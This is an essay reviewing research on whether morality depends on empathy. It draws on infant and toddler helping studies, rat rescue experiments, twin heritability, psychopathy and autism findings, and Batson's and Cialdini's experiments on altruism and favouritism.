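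Hamlin also worked with Geraci, Surian and colleagues on *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, published in 2025. They showed babies about five days old, in a hospital in Sicily, two animations side by side. In each, a grey ball tried to climb a slope and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other. Fourteen of the eighteen babies looked longer at the helpful push. In a control version, the first ball never moved by itself, so the second ball seemed to be pushing an inanimate object, and only six of eighteen babies looked longer at the upward push.

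The researchers registered their plans in advance and repeated the helping experiment, and again fourteen of eighteen babies looked longer at the helping. They had meant to repeat the control version too, but Geraci was changing universities and lost access to newborns. The missing repeat matters because babies in the first control showed an odd preference even though there was nobody to help. In the first of its two one-minute trials, they looked for about 23 seconds at the downward push and 13 seconds at the upward one. The preference for helping in the original experiment also appeared only in the first trial, but in the repeat it did not fade.

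Geraci and colleagues suggest that newborns may like to watch one agent go along with what another is doing, but they don't claim to have found morality in newborns. In a simpler experiment, babies also looked longer at a ball that approached another ball than at one that moved away, although moving closer is not a moral act.

Even if babies do prefer helpers, that preference isn't empathy. A baby could choose the helper because a helpful character is a safer companion, without feeling the climber's frustration. A baby could also feel the climber's frustration without noticing who caused it, and so have no reason to choose either character. The hill experiments test something closer to Mencius's fourth sprout, the sense of approval and disapproval, than to compassion.

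### Toddlers who help unprompted

Helping seems closer to concern than watching a puppet show does. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published the best-known experiments on helping in 2006. In one, a man hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and reached for it in vain. Most eighteen-month-olds picked it up and gave it to him, usually within seconds, although he hadn't asked and offered no reward. They rarely did so if he had thrown the peg down on purpose. Young chimpanzees raised by humans also fetched things that a person was reaching for.

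The children must have understood what the man wanted, which takes some cognitive empathy, and they must have wanted him to have it. They didn't need to share his feelings, which were probably mild. By eighteen months they had also had a lot of practice handing things to delighted parents, which may partly explain their helpfulness.

Comforting a person who is upset is better evidence of concern. *From ape empathy to human morality?* (2014), the philosopher Emma Borg's defence of empathy's place in moral development, cites a finding that children spontaneously comfort one another by the age of one. Comforting must begin at about that age, because Vreden and colleagues report that active helping is rare or absent at ten or eleven months. Infants that young show some concern for a person in distress, but they also get upset themselves.

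Prinz has argued that empathy develops too late to be the foundation of morality. He points out that children under three can tell moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as rules about what to wear. He also cites a 1979 study in which Nancy Eisenberg-Berg told 125 American schoolchildren stories about people whose needs conflicted. Clear appeals to empathy were more common among the high school students than among the younger children.

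Borg objects to how he uses the study. In one story, a village with just enough food has to decide whether to feed a neighbouring village that has lost its crops in a flood. A seven-year-old has to imagine being a whole village and then feel for anonymous people. Borg thinks younger children would show more empathy if they were dealing with another child in front of them. Many of the youngest already gave reasons such as "I'd help because he's hungry", which Eisenberg-Berg took to be a primitive form of empathy.

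Borg's objection shows that Prinz's evidence does not establish that morality comes before empathy. But a child can see that someone is hungry and treat that as a reason to help without feeling hungry or sad. Early comforting and early moral judgement could also develop side by side without one causing the other.

Borg points out that the claim could also be about the species. Morality may have evolved from the empathy of our ape-like ancestors, as de Waal argues, even if a child today could acquire it in another way. In that case the relevant evidence comes from animals.

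### Rats that open doors

In 2011 the neuroscientist Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube and left its cagemate free outside. Over several days most of the free rats learned to open the door. They did not open an empty tube or one that held a toy rat. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, they opened both tubes and often left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

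The free rat may have opened the door out of concern for the trapped one. It may also have found the trapped rat's squeals unpleasant and acted from something like personal distress, or it may have wanted company. Bartal's rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat came out into a separate compartment, but Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2014 that a wish for social contact could still explain the behaviour.

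The same year, Bartal and colleagues reported that white rats freed strangers of their own strain from the tube but not strangers of a black-hooded strain. After two weeks of sharing a cage with one black-hooded rat, they freed black-hooded strangers too. White rats raised from birth among black-hooded rats freed black-hooded strangers but not strangers of their own strain.

So rats show the partiality that Bloom and Prinz criticise in people, but they learn whom to favour. De Waal thinks animals respond more strongly to familiar and similar individuals because they adapted to life in close groups. Heyes thinks we should expect this from learning, since an animal has shared the most frightening and exciting experiences with its companions. The fostered rats fit her theory, but they don't refute de Waal's. In the wild, a rat's earliest companions are usually its relatives, so natural selection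 could have favoured rats that help the kind they grew up with.

Contagion is common among animals, and Heyes lists reports of it in birds, elephants, dogs, pigs and even ants. Defenders of innate empathy think empathy spread among mammals because parents who responded to their young's distress raised more of them. Heyes replies that nearly every animal can learn by association, so her theory also predicts contagion in species that take little care of their young.

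### Twins and genes

Twin studies compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation between twins' empathy scores is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.26 for fraternal twins, the simplest method doubles the difference to get a heritability of 0.48. This method assumes that parents treat fraternal twins as much alike as identical twins.

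In *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many twin studies. They estimated that emotional empathy is 48.3% heritable (margin of error 41.3% to 50.6%) and cognitive empathy 26.9% (18.1% to 35.8%). When researchers measured cognitive empathy with performance tests, such as identifying emotions, the home that twins shared accounted for another 11.9% of the variation, which suggests that families make some difference to how well people understand feelings.

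A study of people's DNA gave a much lower heritability estimate, 0.11. Warrier, Toro and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, examined 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who had filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy. Such estimates are usually lower than those from twins because they include only the effects of the common genetic variants that the method picks up. No single variant had a statistically reliable effect. After correction for the tendency to overestimate the largest effects, even the strongest variant accounted for less than 0.02% of the differences in empathy between people.

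The questionnaire also mixes emotional with cognitive empathy, and relies on people to judge themselves. Its scores have a correlation of only about 0.10 with those on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes. Heyes similarly thinks the twin studies don't distinguish between catching a feeling, understanding it and controlling it. Twins could be inheriting sociability, or skill at keeping calm, rather than a tendency to feel what others feel.

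### Why 48% heritable does not mean 48% innate

Suppose four children take an empathy test on which the average score is 50. Ann and Ben have genes that raise their scores by 3 points, and Cal and Dee have genes that lower theirs by 3. Ann and Cal grow up in warm homes, which add 3 points, and Ben and Dee grow up in cold homes, which subtract 3. Ann scores 56, Ben and Cal score 50, and Dee scores 44. Genes contribute 3 × 3 = 9 to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and homes contribute another 9, so heritability, the share of the variance due to genes, is 9 out of 18, or 50%.

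That is close to the twin estimate for emotional empathy, but it doesn't show where the first 50 points came from. Perhaps every child learned 40 of them from parents who copied its expressions, the kind of learning Heyes proposes. Without that copying, the four children would have scored 16, 10, 10 and 4. The differences between them would be the same, so heritability would be 50% in both cases, even though the children learned most of their empathy in the first.

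Heritability can also change while the genes stay the same:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes add or subtract 3 points | 56 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 50% |
| All homes are alike | 53 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 100% |
| Homes add or subtract 9 points | 62 | 44 | 56 | 38 | 10% |
| Homes add or subtract 3 points, and all four children have the same genes | 53 | 47 | 53 | 47 | 0% |

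Heritability is zero in the last row, yet the children might have been born with all of the 50 points they have in common. So although Abramson and colleagues' figures show that genes explained more of the differences in emotional empathy than in cognitive empathy among the twins studied, we can't conclude that emotional empathy is more innate.

Genes may affect empathy by influencing what children learn. If some babies inherit a stronger interest in faces, they would watch their parents more closely and have more chances to connect expressions with feelings. Identical twins would be alike in this interest, so the resulting empathy would count as heritable in a twin study even though each twin had learned it.

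## Evidence from psychopathy and autism on whether morality needs empathy

Prinz thinks that children could acquire a moral sense without ever sharing another person's feelings. Someone who had never felt another person's joy or misery, but who kept promises and objected when somebody cheated a stranger, would show that he is right. Someone who lacked empathy and robbed people would be weaker evidence against him, because some other defect might explain both the lack of empathy and the crimes. Philosophers have looked for the first kind of person among autistic people and the second among psychopaths, but it has been hard to establish how much empathy either group has.

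### Psychopaths and the teacher's permission

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, a lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published a test of whether psychopaths understand morality, based on the distinction that small children draw between moral rules and conventions. Children say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair put similar questions to ten psychopathic patients in psychiatric hospitals and ten other patients.

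The psychopathic patients failed to separate the two kinds of rule. As Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), they tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever permitted it. They were also less likely than the others to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers. The usual interpretation is that someone who feels nothing for a child in pain can't see why hair-pulling differs from talking in class.

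But a patient who wants to leave hospital has a motive for condemning everything. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore had 109 offenders in prison sort each act into one group or the other. An offender's IQ helped predict how well he did, but his total psychopathy score did not. Levy objects that offenders with more of the emotional signs of psychopathy did worse. Sorting also demands less than Blair's questions did, because a man can put hair-pulling in the right group by knowing what most people would say, whether or not he agrees.

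*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate knowing society's standards from sharing them. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The answers suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others in both their knowledge of society's standards and their agreement with them.

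### Larger samples

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.14 with unusual moral judgement, so it accounted for about 2% of the differences in people's moral judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high. Fewer than one in ten participants came from prisons or psychiatric institutions. Most of the others were students and members of the public who filled in questionnaires about themselves, and we may not learn much from their answers about people like Blair's patients.

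It is also debatable which answers show a moral defect. In one common test, participants say whether they would push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Marshall and colleagues counted "yes" as the atypical answer, and across such dilemmas the correlation with psychopathy was 0.16. But someone who says yes because five deaths are worse than one gets the same score as someone who doesn't mind killing. Other tests measure whether people justify their decisions by general principles or by self-interest. The correlation between psychopathy and scores on these tests was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. A 1977 study found that psychopaths reasoned better than other people.

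The difference was larger when researchers asked which considerations matter morally. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether somebody gets hurt (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more willing than other offenders to excuse accidental harm. When harm is accidental, the main reason to object is the victim's suffering, so we would expect a lack of feeling for victims to affect these judgements. Cardinale and Marsh, in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathic traits also affected people's judgements about causing emotional distress. They think the usual dilemmas don't reveal this effect because people can solve them by applying abstract principles.

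Some psychopaths may know what is right and not care. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy and colleagues gave 102 French students moral dilemmas. Psychopathic traits predicted which action the students would choose, but not which action they judged acceptable. If the same is true of criminal psychopaths, they are better evidence that empathy motivates people to do what is right than that it helps them know what is right.

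### How much empathy psychopaths lack

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. They rate a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, and commonly require a total of at least 25 or 30 for a diagnosis. One item is a lack of empathy, so psychopaths lack empathy partly by definition, and researchers need separate tests to check whether clinicians have rated it correctly.

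Psychopathic people describe themselves as unfeeling. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined 72 articles with 15,016 participants and found a correlation of −0.31 between psychopathy and a standard empathy questionnaire, and −0.29 for the part that measures concern. But many of these studies also measured psychopathy by questionnaire, and some questions on the two forms are nearly the same. Someone who says on both that other people's misfortunes don't move them adds to the correlation without providing new evidence. On three such psychopathy questionnaires, the scales closest to callousness had correlations of about −0.5 or −0.6 with concern. When clinicians rated psychopathy instead, the correlation for the checklist's emotional and interpersonal items was −0.02. That figure comes from only six samples, so it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

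Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?*, reviewed 66 studies of people whom clinicians had assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist. The studies, with 5,711 participants in total, measured empathy by questionnaire or by asking people to identify emotions from faces and videos. Only 182 of the 1,672 results, about 11%, were statistically significant.

Counting results this way is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* quotes the reviewers' explanation that they didn't average the results because over a third of the studies had reported their statistics incompletely. If psychopathy were unrelated to empathy, we would still expect about 84 significant results by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so 182 could reflect a weak relationship. But studies with more statistical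 power, which should detect a real effect more often, reported significant results less often than the others (11% against 19%). The reviewers suspect that researchers tried several analyses and found effects that weren't there. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that 85.4% of 1,573 tests on brain scans found nothing.

Psychopaths might also be able to feel for others but seldom do it unprompted. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment in which 22 men and women on parole looked at pictures of people in pain. When the researchers told them to increase their concern, areas of the brain associated with empathy became more active, even in those with high checklist scores. If psychopaths have empathy but fail to use it, they are a poor example of people without it. Jalava and Griffiths (2017) argue in *Philosophers on Psychopaths*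 that several philosophers have misread or simplified the data to support their own conclusions about whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do.

### What punishment could teach

Prinz accepts that psychopaths lack empathy but denies that this explains their moral failings. He says they also feel unusually little fear and sadness. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019), a review of studies of male offenders, gives some support to his point about fear.

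Defenders of empathy say that a girl who pushes a classmate over and feels none of his pain may learn that teachers punish pushing, but won't understand what is bad about it. Prinz thinks punishment can teach her more than that. A smack frightens her, losing a treat saddens her, and exclusion makes her ashamed. Each time, she also fears losing the love of the adults she depends on, and she copies their outrage when she later sees someone else push. Eventually the thought of pushing upsets her by itself. Prinz thinks moral judgements consist of such emotions, so on his view she now judges that pushing is wrong, though the boy's pain played little part in teaching her this. On this account, a girl who felt little fear or sadness would not learn it, even if she had no other difficulty with empathy.

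Passos-Ferreira replies that people can't share a feeling they are unable to have. A child who feels little fear would therefore have weaker empathy, and the weaker empathy could be what damages her moral development. Both accounts predict that psychopaths will have little fear, little empathy and poor morals, so finding all three together doesn't show which account is right.

She also doubts that imitation can teach a child guilt or regret. A child can copy a frightened face, but can't tell from a guilty face what the person thinks he has done. In another objection, the commentary *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) disputes the assumption that children learn morality through punishment.

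Prinz's account also seems to rely on concern for others. He has described guilt as sadness that we come to feel when we have harmed someone we care about. If the girl doesn't care about the boy, punishment might make her dread being caught, but it is unclear how it would make her feel guilt in Prinz's sense. His claim that she can do without empathy still holds if people can care about one another without sharing feelings, but his account of punishment is less complete than it first looks.

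To separate the effects of fear from those of empathy, we would need people who have ordinary fears and sorrows of their own but don't share other people's. Autistic people once seemed to fit that description.

### Conscientious autistic people

In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autism shows that people can become moral agents without empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking and feeling, yet many are conscientious and think hard about how they should treat people. Kennett took this as support for Kant, because their conscientiousness seemed to come from a wish to act on good reasons. According to Passos-Ferreira, the philosopher Victoria McGeer agreed that autistic people can be moral with little empathy, but thought that feelings such as concern still motivated them. For McGeer, autism is evidence against empathy as the basis of morality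 but not against sentimentalism.

Both arguments depend on whether autistic people lack emotional empathy, the sharing of others' feelings, and the evidence now suggests that many do not. Blair (2005) concluded that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy and with mimicking other people's expressions, but less clearly with emotional empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse pattern. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism* calls it a harmful myth that autistic people lack empathy. It says their emotional empathy is often intact or heightened, and that traditional measures miss how they express it.

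Prinz cites Blair's finding that autistic children reacted normally to distressing photographs, but also a 2007 study by Michael Lombardo and colleagues, which found that autistic people scored lower than others on six empathy scales and higher on personal distress. Prinz suggests that the children in Blair's study were upset for themselves and did not think of the people in the photographs as suffering. That is possible, but questionnaires can also understate empathy. If a scale treats skill at reading people as part of empathy, it will give a low score to a woman who doesn't notice her friend's sadness, even if learning of it would make her miserable.

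This woman lacks cognitive empathy but still feels concern for others. But the evidence that autistic people feel concern for others is less clear than the evidence that they share others' feelings. In studies by Peter Hobson and colleagues, parents reported that their autistic children reacted to other people's moods, but that relatively few showed concern or guilt. Parents can report only what they notice, so children who showed concern in unfamiliar ways would have seemed less concerned than they were.

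Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith raised a different doubt about Kennett's argument. They suggested that autistic people may follow moral rules as if they were conventions. Parents' reports give this some support, since autistic children more often describe an incident as a broken rule than as harm to somebody. But Blair's questions about permission should detect this mistake, and the autistic children he tested answered them as other children do.

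Kennett was probably right that people can be good without being quick to understand others. Someone who finds faces hard to read can ask people how they feel, remember the answer and take it seriously. But her examples don't show that people can be good without sharing other people's feelings, because many autistic people do share them.

### Empathy and aggression

Psychologists have also studied whether ordinary people with less empathy behave worse. In *The (Non)Relation Between Empathy and Aggression* (2014), David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson combined 106 results from studies of adults, including students and criminal offenders. The correlation between empathy and aggression was only −0.11 overall, and it was −0.20 for verbal, −0.12 for physical and −0.09 for sexual aggression.

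Suppose we divide people at the midpoint on both empathy and aggression. With a correlation of −0.11, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people in the less empathic half would be in the more aggressive half, compared with about 46 of every 100 in the more empathic half. A person's empathy score would therefore be a poor predictor of how aggressive they are.

Vachon and colleagues note that the studies relied on a few questionnaires, and inaccurate measures make correlations look weaker. People also have many reasons not to hit each other, including fear of the police, so someone can be peaceful without being kind. The result counts against the popular belief that cruelty comes mainly from a lack of empathy, but it is much weaker evidence about whether empathy leads people to help.

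It also doesn't settle whether people need *some* empathy. Among people who all eat plenty of fruit, those who eat the most won't have noticeably less scurvy, but a sailor who gets no vitamin C will fall ill. Empathy could be like this if a little of it in childhood is enough. Testing this idea requires studying people with almost no empathy, so the doubts about whether psychopaths belong in that group matter a great deal.

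### Necessity, development and sufficiency

Prinz claims that moral development doesn't require empathy. A good person without empathy would support this claim only if she had never had any. If she lost it at forty, she may still be applying what she learned from sharing other people's feelings when she was young. Research on psychopathy and autism has not yet found a convincing example of a good person who never had empathy.

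Studies that compare adults can't easily show whether morality needs empathy, because by then fear, empathy and upbringing have affected one another for decades. It would be better to follow children from infancy, measuring how strongly they react to other people's distress and to threats to themselves. If children with ordinary fear and very little empathy grew up to be considerate, Prinz would be right that morality doesn't need empathy. If they learned the rules but broke them whenever nobody was watching, Passos-Ferreira's account would look better.

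The same research bears on whether empathy is sufficient for goodness. If Larsen and colleagues are right, many offenders with high checklist scores have about as much empathy as the comparison groups, and it did not stop them from committing crimes. However, most of the studies tested offenders, so if offenders in general have little empathy, a psychopath could have as much as other offenders and still have less than most people. Many of the tests also required participants only to recognise fear in a photograph, which they could do without feeling any fear themselves.

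## Laboratory experiments on empathy, unselfish help and unfairness

Bloom agrees that people with little empathy are not especially likely to be violent. He objects to what people do when they feel a lot of it. In a 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council, he compared empathy to a spotlight, which makes us care about whoever it falls on but not about anyone else. He thinks we direct it at people who are attractive or resemble us, and that it is insensitive to the number of people affected. He also thinks that it makes us short-sighted, and that it encourages violence because stories about victims make people want to retaliate.

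To illustrate empathy's short-sightedness, Bloom imagines that a vaccine saves many children but makes one girl ill, and she dies. We can feel for her parents but not for those whose children would have died without the vaccine, because nobody knows who they are, so the authorities will probably end the programme. Something similar happened in Massachusetts, where a prisoner, Willie Horton, committed a rape and an assault while on temporary release. The state shut the scheme down, although Bloom says analyses at the time suggested it was reducing violent crime. He also warns that tourists who give money to child beggars may be paying gangs that enslave and maim children.

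The tourists probably act from empathy. It is less clear that the people of Massachusetts did, since many may have feared for their own families. To find out how much of the harm comes from empathy, we need to know what the same people would have done with less of it. Researchers can approach this by trying to raise or lower empathy in people chosen at random.

All of Bloom's charges assume that empathy moves people to act, and he says it makes us kinder to the person we are thinking about. Prinz thinks it does so only when helping requires little or no sacrifice. He says we might give a homeless woman loose change, but we won't buy her lunch, let alone pay her rent. But in Batson's best-known experiment, helping meant accepting electric shocks.

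### Taking Elaine's place

In 1981 Batson and colleagues told 44 women studying psychology at the University of Kansas that they would watch another student, Elaine, receive electric shocks while she worked. Elaine was really an actress on videotape, and nobody received any shocks. She appeared to find the shocks very unpleasant, and explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

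Half the women had read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values and interests, which Batson expected to make them more concerned about her. The other half had read one suggesting that she didn't. The researchers also varied how easily the women could escape. Some had agreed to watch only the first two of ten rounds, so they could refuse to help and leave. The others would have to watch Elaine suffer through all ten if they refused.

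| Women who offered to take the shocks | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine seemed similar to them | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Someone who only wants to end her own discomfort will leave if she can, because leaving is easier than taking the shocks. If she has to stay and watch, she may prefer to swap places. The women who thought they had little in common with Elaine behaved this way. But leaving won't satisfy someone who wants Elaine's suffering to stop, because Elaine will go on suffering. The women who thought Elaine was like them helped about equally often whether or not they could leave. The groups were tiny, so the exact proportions mean little, but the gap between 2 and 10 helpers is hard to put down to chance.

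Similarity might have affected the women in ways other than increasing their concern, so in a second experiment, with 48 women, the researchers gave them a harmless pill and lied about its side effects. Women who believed the pill caused uneasiness blamed it for their uneasiness and concluded that they felt mainly concern for Elaine. Ten of 12 helped when leaving was easy, and 7 of 12 when it was hard. Women who believed the pill caused warmth concluded that their reaction to Elaine was mainly distress. Only 4 of 12 helped when leaving was easy, compared with 9 of 12 when it was hard.

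These experiments are evidence that concern, though not necessarily shared feeling, can move people to accept pain for someone else. They also support Bloom's charge that empathy favors people similar to us. When leaving was easy and Elaine's questionnaire answers differed from theirs, nine of eleven women left rather than help her.

Prinz is also partly right about what happens when helping is hard on the helper. In 1983 Batson's group found that when they made the shocks sound clearly painful, even participants who had reported mostly concern tended to act like people who wanted relief for themselves.

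### Whether the helpers were really after something else

A woman who refuses to help Elaine can stop watching her but will still remember refusing, so she might accept the shocks to avoid feeling guilty. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. An altruist can still gain from helping, as long as the gain wasn't the ultimate goal. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview by supporters of Batson's view, lists three gains that people might really be after: relief from the distress of watching, which the Elaine experiments tested; avoiding punishment, including blame and guilt; and getting a reward, such as praise or a warm glow.

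To test whether people help to avoid blame, Fultz and colleagues (1986) led some participants to believe that nobody, not even the person in need, would know if they declined. Those who felt more empathy were still more likely to offer help. But people can also blame themselves, so in 1988 Batson's group gave some participants an excuse, such as telling them that most people before them had refused. Participants who felt little concern used the excuse, while those who felt more concern mostly helped anyway.

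The 1988 experiments also tested whether people help for the warm glow of having helped. Participants who felt concern were about as pleased when the other person's trouble ended without their help as when they ended it themselves. Someone who wanted the satisfaction of helping should have been disappointed in the first case.

Prinz accepts that neither guilt nor reward can explain these results alone, but he thinks the two together might. A woman with an excuse for refusing might still help in order to feel good about herself, and one who couldn't expect to feel good might still help to avoid guilt. He wants an experiment that removes both motives at once, which he admits would be hard to design. Eric Stocks and colleagues came close in 2009, when they told some participants that a memory technique would soon make them forget the person who needed help. Someone who expects to forget has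 no reason to expect lasting guilt or satisfaction, yet participants who felt concern still helped. The experiment works only if they believed this odd story, and they might still have expected a moment of satisfaction before they forgot. Even so, the selfish explanation now has to assume several motives, with a different one leading people to help each time an experimenter removes another.

Prinz also argues that people don't need empathy to act morally, because other feelings can move them. Activists may work for the pride it brings them, and members of a majority may support a minority partly out of guilt. Outrage leads people to protest, and disgust has led conservatives to campaign against gay marriage without feeling anything for the couples. He is right, but this is compatible with Batson's view that concern is a real, unselfish motive that can exist alongside the others Prinz lists.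 The gay marriage example is also weak support for relying on these other feelings instead of empathy.

### Cialdini's oneness

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues offered a different selfish explanation in 1997. They argued that when you take someone's perspective, you begin to see part of yourself in her, so helping her is partly helping yourself. They asked students to imagine that someone, ranging from a near stranger to a close relative, was in trouble. The students said how much they would help, how much concern they would feel, and how much they would feel at one with the person. They said they would feel more concern for people closer to them and do more to help them. But once the researchers accounted for oneness, concern did little or nothing to help predict who would help.

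Batson's group replied the same year with experiments on students who read about another student in need. Participants who felt more empathy for her helped more, whether she attended their own university or a different one, and measures of how much they felt merged with her did not explain the difference. Cialdini's group answered in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that Batson had not ruled out all the reasonable selfish explanations at once. They concluded that the overlap people feel between themselves and others accounts for help that requires sacrifice, and that empathy by itself leads at best to superficial help.

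Cialdini's experiments are weaker than Batson's in one respect, because the students only predicted how they would feel in imaginary situations. McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, left such experiments out of their review because people are often bad at predicting their feelings, especially about seeing someone suffer.

It is also doubtful that helping someone you feel at one with is selfish. A mother may feel that her son is part of her, but she knows which of them will get the shock. If she takes it so that he won't suffer, her aim is still his welfare. Prinz doesn't think Cialdini's objection weakens Batson's position much either, since oneness and empathy both involve identifying with the victim. If Cialdini is right, the more important consequence is that willingness to make sacrifices depends heavily on closeness, which supports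 the charge of bias.

### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

The women who offered to take Elaine's place would have suffered the consequences themselves. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson and colleagues (1995) studied what happens when helping one person harms someone else.

In one experiment, sixty students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for a treatment that could make the rest of her life more comfortable. Before the interview, the researchers told half the students to imagine how Sheri felt and the other half to stay objective. Afterward, they unexpectedly gave the students a chance to move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who had waited longer or were in greater need. Of the 30 students told to imagine her feelings, 22 (73%) moved her up, compared with 10 of the 30 (33%)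 told to stay objective.

In the Elaine and Sheri experiments, people put one person's welfare first. They made sacrifices to help Elaine and disadvantaged other children to help Sheri, and concern for either one gave them no reason to think about anybody else. The same motive can therefore produce both admirable sacrifice and injustice. The students gave up nothing by moving Sheri, so even a motive as weak as Prinz describes would have been enough.

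In the other 1995 experiment, each student had to assign two other people to tasks, one more attractive than the other, and could do it by a fair method such as tossing a coin. Some first read a message in which one of these people described a personal trouble. Participants who felt empathy for this person were more likely to skip the fair method and give them the better task. Afterwards, those who had shown favouritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral than using an impartial method. Empathy had led them to act against a principle they still accepted, but it distorted their moral judgment less here than Bloom and Prinz suggest.

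Bloom and Prinz both cite the waiting list against empathy, and both recommend concern, or compassion, instead. But Batson measured the students' empathy by asking how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they felt, so he was measuring concern. His paper is subtitled "When compassion and justice conflict". Bloom could reply that the students were imagining how Sheri felt, and that this shared feeling may have caused both their partiality and their concern. That is possible, but the experiment gives no reason to believe it. Anyone who cares about Sheri for her own sake has a motive to move her up, whether or not they feel her pain. The waiting list is therefore at least as much of a problem for concern as for empathy.

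Researchers have also found that concern can displace fairness when people divide money. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016), participants normally divided a sum fairly evenly with another person, but after an exercise that made them feel for a suffering recipient, they gave away more than 70%. In Wang's *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* (2025), 111 Chinese children aged ten to twelve played similar games. Those who felt concern for the other player were more willing to accept offers that left them with less than their share, and more likely to reject offers that gave them more. Most people would call this generosity, since the children gave up money that would have been theirs. No one else lost by it, whereas other patients did when the students helped Sheri.

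### Jurors and displays of emotion

In a courtroom, empathy for one person can also come at another's expense. Prinz cites a 2002 study by Olga Tsoudis in which mock jurors proposed harsher sentences when the victim was visibly emotional, and lighter ones when the defendant showed regret. He objects that such displays depend partly on how expressive people are. A woman who describes a burglary in a flat voice may have suffered as much as one who sobs, and the burglar is equally guilty either way. In *Rodney King and O.J. Revisited* (2002), Johnson, Simmons and colleagues induced white students to feel different amounts of empathy for a defendant, and those who felt the most chose milder punishments.

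Real court sentences may be harder to sway. Between the 1980s and 2000, American states began at different times to let victims tell the court how a crime had affected them. In *Balancing Emotional Scales*, Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki compared sentences before and after the change, using 918,152 records of robbery, rape and assault from 21 states, and found no reliable difference for any of the three crimes. The test is large and realistic, but the records don't show in which cases a victim spoke. Judges decide most sentences in the United States, and they may have more practice than jurors at keeping their feelings in check.

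Kahhale and colleagues suspected that the victims' statements changed little because people already feel for victims without reading them. To test this, they asked 183 people recruited online to read a police report about a man guilty of a car burglary and an assault, and to propose a sentence. Some participants also read a statement from the victim, the defendant, or both.

| Statement | Participants | Average proposed sentence (years) |
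|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 4.2 |
| Victim's only | 49 | 6.3 |
| Defendant's only | 45 | 2.4 |
| Both | 49 | 3.2 |

The victim's statement seems to add two years to the sentence, but answers in that group varied widely, and at least one participant proposed forty years. When Kahhale and colleagues combined this experiment with a second one, the defendant's statement had a much stronger effect than the victim's. People who read only the facts felt for the victim and tended to see the defendant as less than human. Those who read both statements felt for both men.

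The experiment can't establish that more empathy made the participants fairer, because nobody knows the right sentence. In Sheri's case, unfairness could be judged independently, because other children had greater need. This experiment shows only that feeling for one side affected the verdict, and that people had taken a side before anyone tried to stir their feelings.

### What the instructions do

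Batson's method compares people who imagine someone's feelings with people who stay objective, but that comparison alone can't show which instruction changed their concern. McAuliffe and colleagues combined 177 results from 85 papers that used such instructions, some of which also included people who received no instructions. Compared with no instructions, telling people to stay objective reduced their concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not reliably increase it. Most people apparently feel for a single person in distress without any prompting. Trying to stay objective can also have only a modest effect. In one experiment the review describes, people without instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people who tried to stay objective rated it at 5.07.

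In the waiting list experiment, students who heard Sheri's story without any instructions would therefore probably have felt about as much as those who imagined her feelings. If they had also acted like them, the share who acted unfairly would have been closer to 73% than to 33%. That would make Bloom's complaint more serious, because favouritism would be people's normal response. It would also suggest that a short reminder to be objective more than halved the share of students who acted unfairly.

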